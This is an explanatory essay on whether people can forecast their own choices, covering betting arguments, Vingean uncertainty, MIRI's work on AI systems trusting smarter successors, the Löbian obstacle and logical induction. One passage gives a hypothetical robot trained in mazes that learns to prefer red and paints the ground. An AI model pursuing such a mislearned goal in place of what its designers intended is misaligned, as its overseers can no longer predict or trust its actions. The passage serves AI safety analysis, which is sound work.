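Suppose that somebody offers Clara a bet that pays $10 if she orders white, at a price of $9. She now has four options:

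| | Buys the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Orders white | $11 | $10 |
| Orders red | −$3 | $6 |

At any price below $10, her best plan is to buy the bet and order white. At exactly $10, she loses nothing by buying. So her betting rate for white is 10/10. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will order white, and red is no longer an option.

The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision. Principles of rational choice are meant for deciding which options to reject, but there would be none left to reject. Levi avoids this result by not assigning probabilities to the options. He considers such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, though he doesn't claim that a person who assigns them contradicts herself.

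Rabinowicz replies that wanting to do two things together doesn't imply wanting to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate without changing lanes. Similarly, if Clara has any doubt that she will order white, she shouldn't pay $10 for a bet that can pay at most $10. Levi answers that she has no room for doubt, because she controls both the bet and the order. If she considers the bet on its own, she is no longer deliberating about the wine.

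Levi seems right about how much Clara should pay. But her willingness to pay it shows only that she can make the bet safe by ordering white, not that she was certain of ordering white before anyone offered her the bet. Levi's argument doesn't establish the strong version of the thesis unless we assume that betting rates are always probabilities.

Hájek disputes other steps. Clara may be certain that she will choose rationally but still be working out which choice is rational, and until she finishes, both wines are serious possibilities. She may also reasonably doubt that she will choose rationally. Being certain that she won't do something also doesn't make her unable to do it. If the restaurant served shots of petrol, she could order one even though she is certain she won't.

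Refusing to assign these probabilities also has awkward consequences. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believing that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq. If he can't give a probability to choosing Iraq, he can't give one to his wife worrying either, since the two would have to be equal.

#### Do these probabilities have a use?

Spohn also argued, more simply, that people choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so probabilities for their own acts have no role in their decisions. Rabinowicz answers that people can at least use these probabilities to save time, because there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive option that one is unlikely to choose.

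In some problems they do more than save time. In a well-known example called "Death in Damascus", a man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death is already waiting in the city where it has forecast that he will be, and its forecasts are almost always right. If the man thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability a, he should think that Death is there with about the same probability. His chances of survival are then about

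1 − a in Aleppo, and a in Damascus.

The more he leans towards Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. The two are equally good only when a is one half, which is the same fixed point as in matching pennies. Hájek describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which a person deliberates by adjusting a forecast of their own choice. The person starts with probabilities for the options, raises the probabilities of those that look better than average, and repeats this until the probabilities settle. If the man makes small enough adjustments, he ends up at one half.

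### Predicting a choice and knowing it by deciding

In Hieronymi's example, you might expect to lose a tennis match because you predict that you will, or because you have decided to lose on purpose. You would base the prediction on evidence, such as your opponent's strength, and the decision on reasons for losing, such as wanting to let a friend win. Whether you will lose is a different question from whether to lose, and no amount of evidence about what you will do amounts to deciding to do it. Clara may be 90 per cent sure that she will order white because she ordered it on 18 of her last 20 visits, but she still has to decide what to order.

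The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2002 that decisions are a special kind of belief. As Liu and Price describe this view, Clara's belief that she will decide on white can make itself true. As she thinks of reasons for white, her confidence that she will choose it rises, and once she is certain, she has decided. She can change her mind without new evidence about herself, because the new belief is itself evidence that it is true. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that this evidence can outweigh earlier correlations between a person's acts and the state of the world, such as those in Newcomb's problem. He still denies that the probability of an act is ever a reason to do it.

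Ismael's similar account from 2012 treats a decision as knowledge that makes itself true. If Clara settles on the belief that she will order white wine, she orders it, and the same is true of red. Each belief is a fixed point, like the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run. Evidence about Clara doesn't have to determine which belief she adopts, because she can choose based on which wine she prefers.

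A forecast based on her past orders, by contrast, doesn't make itself true. If the waiter announces that she always has white, she can order red. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, argues that this ability to act against any forecast one hears is a practical kind of freedom, which people can have even if the laws of nature are deterministic.

#### Looking through the question

Liu and Price accept much of Joyce's account but ask why a person who is deciding may ignore the evidence of their own past choices. The fact that the result proves itself true is not enough to justify this. Suppose a coin has a sentence printed on each face, one announcing heads and the other tails. The sentence that lands face up will always be true, but evidence that the coin is biased still matters before the toss.

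Their explanation is that people normally answer questions about their own present state of mind by looking at the world. If somebody asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window instead of studying yourself. If somebody asks Clara what she is going to drink, she thinks about the wines. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, give the example of a guest whose host asks, "Will you have toast?" and then, "Do you expect to order toast today?" For a guest who is still deciding, the second question just repeats the first. On this view, people who are deliberating about an act can't also hold a forecast of it based on evidence about themselves.

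Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. Joyce counts an intention as a belief even while it is still forming, and so allows people to have beliefs about what they are about to do. Levi would not call such an intention a belief or a prediction. But neither thinks people should treat their own current choice as one more event to forecast from past behaviour.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a person can keep such a forecast in mind while deciding. Hájek argues that people have more evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, because they can also notice their own slight inclinations. Vavova objects in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek misses the most plausible version of the thesis, and that it remains puzzling whether people can rationally take such evidence into account.

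Hieronymi's adoption case suggests that a person can have a forecast of a choice while making it. You still believe your friend's forecast while you think about whether to adopt, and nothing seems to force you to give it up. Liu and Price could reply that the forecast stays in your memory but plays no part in your deliberation, like a forecast on a smartphone in your pocket. Their thesis would then be true but much weaker, because it would no longer rule out having such a forecast.

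### Next year's choice

Suppose Clara tries to forecast what she will order at a party next year. If the regress argument works, it applies here too, because she may remember the forecast and react to it. If Hampshire, Ginet and Pears are right, she also can't know what she will decide next year unless she has already decided, though she could still assign it a probability.

Spohn's betting argument seems to rule out even giving a probability to a future choice, because a bet on red that Clara buys today would give her a reason to order red next year. Rabinowicz considers this a serious problem for the argument, since people clearly can give probabilities to their future choices. One solution is to suppose that she will forget the bet as soon as she buys it, so that it can't affect her order and her betting rate can measure her probability. This works for next year's choice, but not if she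 chooses the bet and the wine at the same moment, because she has no time to forget the bet.

Levi, Joyce, and Liu and Price apply their restrictions only to the present choice. Levi thinks people can forecast their own later choices just as they forecast other people's. For example, a guest can say on Monday that they expect to have toast on Tuesday without ordering it. Rabinowicz, Hájek and Hieronymi allow forecasts of both present and future choices.

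Treating the two cases differently creates a problem when next year arrives. If Clara has given herself a 70 per cent probability of choosing white all year, she has to give this up as she opens the wine list, even though her evidence hasn't changed. Hájek points out that this breaks the standard rule that people should revise probabilities only in response to evidence. Liu and Price compare Clara with the detective Miss Marple, who was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler was guilty. At lunch she found a new clue, and now, as she paces the garden, she has dropped her old probability but hasn't yet reached a new one. The comparison is imperfect, because Miss Marple has learned something and Clara hasn't. Liu and Price acknowledge this, and explain the difference by saying that deliberation replaces the question of what Clara will do with the question of what to do.

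Forecasts of one's later choices are often necessary for a good decision now. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in philosophy who has good reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. Suppose that accepting the invitation and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth −5, and declining is worth 0. If he would write it with probability p, accepting is worth

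10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

on average. He should accept only if p is above one third. If he finishes one review in ten, accepting is worth −3.5, so he should decline. He could also make a bet with a friend that he will finish. The effect that makes bets a poor measure of Clara's beliefs would then be useful, because the bet would give him another reason to write.

But people can also use a forecast as an excuse. In an example that Hieronymi takes from the philosopher Stephen White, Pierre expects he will eventually reveal a friend's secret, so he reveals it now to impress a popular crowd. In another version, Pierre reveals it now because he expects he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would hurt his friend much more. His forecast may be equally accurate in both versions, but he uses it to protect his friend only in the second.

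## A weaker reasoner forecasting a stronger one, or its own later self

Professor Procrastinate can forecast his later self from his past behavior, because he will think much as he does now. A chess master is harder for a novice to forecast. The novice can't predict the master's next move, but can easily predict who will win if the master is playing another novice.

A novice cannot be good at forecasting a master's moves, because anyone who could name the master's move in every position could play as well as the master by making that move.

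The novelist Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later named the idea after Vinge. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that when we think about an agent more intelligent than we are, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their result. For example, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't foresee its moves, or they would have played as well as it did, but they knew it would choose moves that tended to win.

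### Moves and results

If the novice gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance, these forecasts will be calibrated over many such positions, though almost useless.

But probabilities for each move don't determine a forecast of the game's outcome. An example on LessWrong uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities the novice would give to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The novice's forecast of the next move in any given position is therefore the same for both players, but the novice expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose to any decent opponent.

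Suppose that in each position the novice assigns a total probability of 90 per cent to sound moves and 10 per cent to blunders, without knowing which are which. RandomBlue, which draws its moves from these probabilities, has a 0.9⁴⁰ chance, or about 1.5 per cent, of getting through 40 moves without a blunder. The novice knows that Deep Blue will almost certainly manage it, because the novice is unsure which moves are sound but confident that Deep Blue will find them. A move that the novice thought unlikely is probably better than it looked if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a mistake if RandomBlue does.

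A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether we could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. We could in theory, but if the computer examines 200 million positions a second and a person checks one a second, reproducing one second of its search would take the person over six years. This person could also play as well as Deep Blue in a game without a clock, since the two differ only in speed, so the example doesn't contradict the principle.

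The principle applies only to someone who can predict the moves in every position. A novice who has memorised the master's favourite opening may predict the first ten moves correctly but have no idea what comes next. The principle also fails in very simple games. Most adults know the best way to play noughts and crosses, so no opponent, however intelligent, can surprise them with a better one. A player's superiority at chess makes only their chess moves hard to predict. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, the novice knows that a chess program won't reach out and upset the board.

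### Whether knowing the goal is enough

The novice can forecast the result because the master is trying to win and is good at it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that we can't rely on this kind of knowledge when we forecast advanced AI systems. They consider three things that a system's "goal" could be:

- It could be a summary of what the system does, in the sense that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. We would then have to know how the system behaves before we could know its goal.
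- It could be something the system learned in training. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to prefer the colour red, and if it later gets hold of some red paint, it may paint the ground with it.
- It could be something engineers built in. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that knowing such a goal would solve the problem, but they see no prospect of advanced systems that have one.

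The first point is weaker than it looks, because a summary of past behaviour is evidence about future behaviour. If a master has won 95 of 100 games against novices, we can expect another win under the same rules without knowing anything else about the master's mind. This kind of evidence fails when the task changes, so the robot's record in mazes is little help in predicting what it will do with paint.

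The essay also argues that certainty about such systems is impossible. It assumes that no intelligent system can be certain what it will conclude before it deliberates. If a simple program could forecast with certainty whether the system would ever do harm, the system could run that program on itself and learn the result early, so no such program can exist. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum limit this conclusion to certainty because people often predict their own choices with high probability, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

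Even with this limit, the argument seems to rule out too much. We can know that a system won't do a certain kind of thing without knowing what it will decide. A chess computer may have to search for its next move, but anyone who reads its code can be certain that the move will be legal. The essay makes a similar point against an earlier argument, which used the halting problem to show that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it is safe. The same is true of telling whether a program works as a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators.

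### Believing what one expects to believe

Someone who will learn more by tomorrow, or think for longer, can also treat their later self as a stronger reasoner. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle for this case called Reflection. Roughly, it tells people to believe now what they expect to believe later. If P is your present probability and Q(A) is the probability you will give to A at some later time, then

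P(A, given that Q(A) = r) = r.

Suppose Clara will read a weather report tonight. She thinks it is equally likely to leave her 80 per cent sure or 30 per cent sure of rain tomorrow. She should therefore be 55 per cent sure now, the average of the two.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with an argument about bets. Suppose Clara is now 70 per cent sure that it will rain, but knows that tonight she will be only 50 per cent sure. She would pay $70 now for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and sell it tonight for $50. A bookmaker who knew her probabilities could therefore plan to take $20 from her whatever the weather. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) nevertheless calls the principle counterintuitive, and reports that David Christensen and other critics thought it had unacceptable consequences.

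In a reply, van Fraassen (1995) observes that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who knows that the sirens' song will impair his judgement. If Ulysses expects the song to convince him that steering towards the rocks is safe, he should not believe now that it is safe. He could lose money to a bookmaker who knew about the song, but the fault would lie in his later judgement.

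Forgetting is another exception. Clara is certain that she had soup for lunch today. A year from now she will have forgotten, and may give it a probability of 10 per cent because she has soup about one day in ten. Her later doubt is no reason for her to doubt it today. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, treats van Fraassen's principle as being about learning and other changes for the better, and adds a similar backward-looking principle for changes such as forgetting.

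The principle is therefore reasonable only for people who have grounds to trust their later judgement. A reasoner that accepts nothing without proof has trouble finding such grounds.

### When trust requires a proof

Suppose a program takes an action only if it has proved that the action is safe. It is about to hand over to a faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The present program can't foresee what its successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee. For every action a, it has to prove:

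If there is a proof that a is safe, then a is safe.

By Löb's theorem, which explained why two FairBots cooperate, the axioms can prove "if there is a proof that this action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions that they already prove to be safe. For example, they can't prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" unless they also prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system of axioms can't prove that everything it proves is true. A forum post called *Vingean Reflection* concludes that it seems impossible for an agent that relies on such proofs to trust its future selves without predicting which actions they will take.

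People often trust their own later thinking. In LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, a chess player decides to think for another minute. The player can't predict those thoughts, but wouldn't spend the extra minute if they were likely to be about how to lose.

This problem has been prominent in the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on "Vingean reflection", their term for how an AI system could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. A system that could predict its successors' actions in detail would already be as intelligent as they are, so a less intelligent system has to reason about them abstractly. For example, it might show that every action a successor takes will meet some condition, without listing the actions. According to Fallenstein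 and Soares, the usual model of a rational agent, which chooses whatever has the highest expected value, doesn't capture this kind of reasoning. They turned to agents that rely on proof because these seemed the best formal model available, although they doubted that real systems would act only on proofs.

One solution is for each version to use weaker axioms than the one before, because a strong system can prove that a weaker one is consistent. *a simple model of the loebstacle*, another forum post, calls this a descending chain. If the first program has axioms of strength 10 and each successor's are one step weaker, the chain ends after ten replacements. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, added the rule "if a statement is provable, then it is true" to a program that checks proofs, and justified it by assuming an additional axiom about extremely large infinite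 sets. Here too, stronger assumptions are used to justify weaker ones.

Some designs trust their successors without running out of axioms, but they can run into the "procrastination paradox". Suppose a button has to be pressed at least once, and it doesn't matter when. Today's program proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it. Tomorrow's version does the same, and the button never gets pressed. *Vingean Reflection* lists later designs that avoid this.

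Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* questions whether stable self-improvement needs a separate solution, because any reasoner as capable as a human would probably treat trust in its successors as a special case of making decisions while uncertain about mathematics. But this requires a theory of how to reason under that uncertainty.

### A market in mathematical sentences

The ordinary rules of probability don't allow for this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and the rules require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. So anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would have to be certain about the digit, even without calculating it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents "logical induction" as a partial solution. *Logical Induction*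 (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the full theory.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent. Every day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. By day n, for example, it may have listed every sentence with a proof of at most n characters. Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to prepare its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

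Each day, we value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the list so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits the market.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 11, the trader never risks more than the $5 it spent in the first ten days. By day 1,000 it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing, so these prices fail the test.

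A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but can never settle which. A trader who buys ten shares in the first at 20 cents and ten in the second at 30 cents pays $5 for shares that must be worth at least $10. If those prices persisted, the trader could repeat this forever. Efficient traders can profit this way from any lasting inconsistency they can find, so a market that meets the criterion can't contain one.

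#### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can calculate prices that meet the criterion. On day n, the program combines the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders into a single firm. It limits each trader's losses and gives less weight to traders further down the list. It then finds prices at which the firm's orders that day can't gain more than 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm's total gains are therefore less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because the other traders' losses are limited. Since the firm's gains are bounded, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

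Suitable prices exist because of Brouwer's theorem, which also guarantees correct forecasts for a continuous electorate. The theorem applies to a rule that raises the price of every sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping prices between $0 and $1. At a fixed point, where the rule leaves all prices unchanged, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The theorem requires the firm's orders to change continuously with the prices, so Garrabrant and colleagues allow only traders whose orders do.

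This program is computable and Solomonoff's predictor is not, but both succeed partly because they have more computational power than their opponents. The program can spend far longer computing its prices than any trader can spend computing its orders.

#### Learning faster than the theorem prover

The market can price sentences correctly long before the theorem prover can settle them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it will. The theorem prover can confirm this for input n only by running the program, which takes 2ⁿ days, or about a billion days for input 30. Yet the price on day n of the claim about input n approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and gain at least 5 cents per share.

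The same reasoning applies to the halting problem. If a fast program can list programs that all eventually stop, the market learns to assign each of them a high probability of stopping. If the listed programs instead all run forever, but this can't be proved, the market may never assign certainty to their running forever. But the price of "program n stops within 2ⁿ steps" still tends to 0, and likewise for any other computable time limit. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because the market's prices may be wrong about any particular program for a very long time.

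### A sentence about its own price

The market also learns to forecast its own prices. Suppose that each day it prices a sentence and also the claim "Today, the price of that sentence is between 60 and 70 cents." The claim's price tends to $1 when the sentence's price is clearly inside this range and to $0 when it is clearly outside. There is no guarantee when the sentence's price is very close to 60 or 70 cents, but this margin of uncertainty shrinks over time.

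A contrarian sentence seems to make such forecasts impossible. For each day n, consider the sentence "On day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents." Depending on the price, a trader who buys a share makes the following profit or loss:

| Price on day n | Is the sentence true? | Buyer's profit per share |
|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | Yes | 30 cents |
| 79.9 cents | Yes | 20.1 cents |
| 80 cents | No | −80 cents |
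| 90 cents | No | −90 cents |

As with Ismael's box, neither definite forecast, a price of $1 or a price of 0, would be correct.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price nevertheless tends to 80 cents as n grows. If the price kept returning to 75 cents or less, a trader could buy a share each time and gain at least 25 cents, because the sentence is true on those days. If it kept returning to 85 cents or more, a trader could sell a share each time and gain at least 85 cents, because the sentence is then false. By waiting for the theorem prover to settle each bet before making another, the trader would limit its risk and exploit the market. The same argument works for any gap, however small, so the price must converge to 80 cents. For a sentence with a different threshold p, the price tends to p.

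A trader who bought below 80 cents and sold at 80 or above would break this result, since it would trade at every price and always profit. Continuity rules this trader out, because a trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can see the price only to a limited precision, and the price ends up so close to 80 cents that they can't tell which side it is on.

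At these prices, a buyer gains about 20 cents if the price is just below the threshold and loses about 80 cents if it isn't. The buyer breaks even if the sentence is true four times in five:

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning as close to 80 per cent as we like, although they don't show that it settles there. So 80 per cent is a reasonable probability as well as a stable price.

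A reflective oracle handles a contrarian program by answering at random, but these prices are deterministic. Anyone with enough time to calculate the exact price on day n can tell for certain whether that day's sentence is true. Only reasoners without that time have to treat the sentence as if it had an 80 per cent chance of being true.

### Trusting later prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version of van Fraassen's principle for a reasoner that learns by thinking. In the long run, the price of a sentence today is close to the market's current expectation of its price on a given later day. Conditional on that later price being above 95 cents, the market's probability for the sentence is at least about 95 per cent, even if the sentence seems unlikely today.

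But the principle can't hold exactly. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price on a certain later day is below 50 cents. If the price on that day is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false. So today's probability for the sentence, given a later price of exactly 50 cents, should be close to 0 instead of 50 per cent. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, today's probability is about 50 per cent. This exception arises because the sentence refers to the later price and not to today's. Unlike in Ulysses's case, nothing impairs the later reasoner.

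The market can trust its later prices despite Löb's theorem because it doesn't have to prove that they will be right. It can also gain confidence in its own axioms without proving them consistent. If the theorem prover uses Peano arithmetic, the market becomes more and more confident that no contradiction can be proved within n characters, 2ⁿ characters, or any other computable limit. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which puts no limit on the length of the proof, settles strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms can neither prove nor refute it.

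### How long the guarantees take

These results describe what happens in the long run. We could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the market would still meet the criterion.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, the day after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If there is a proof, we eventually find it. If there isn't, the price settles below $1, so for some margin it will be too low after the computed day, which shows that the sentence is not provable. But no program can decide provability in Peano arithmetic for every sentence.

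The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To check a single set of prices for 100 sentences, it may have to consider more than 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use, and they leave open whether an approximation with a limited set of simple traders would work well.

A reasoner can be right to trust its later judgement without knowing what that judgement will be. Suppose it is 10 per cent sure that a distant digit of π is a 7, and knows it will calculate the digit by next week. It sees a 10 per cent chance that its later probability will be 100 per cent and a 90 per cent chance that it will be 0, which averages to its current 10 per cent. If it can win $1 by correctly saying whether the digit is a 7, answering "no" today earns 90 cents on average. Waiting for the calculation earns the full dollar, so the reasoner should pay up to 10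 cents to wait, even though it can't predict its answer.
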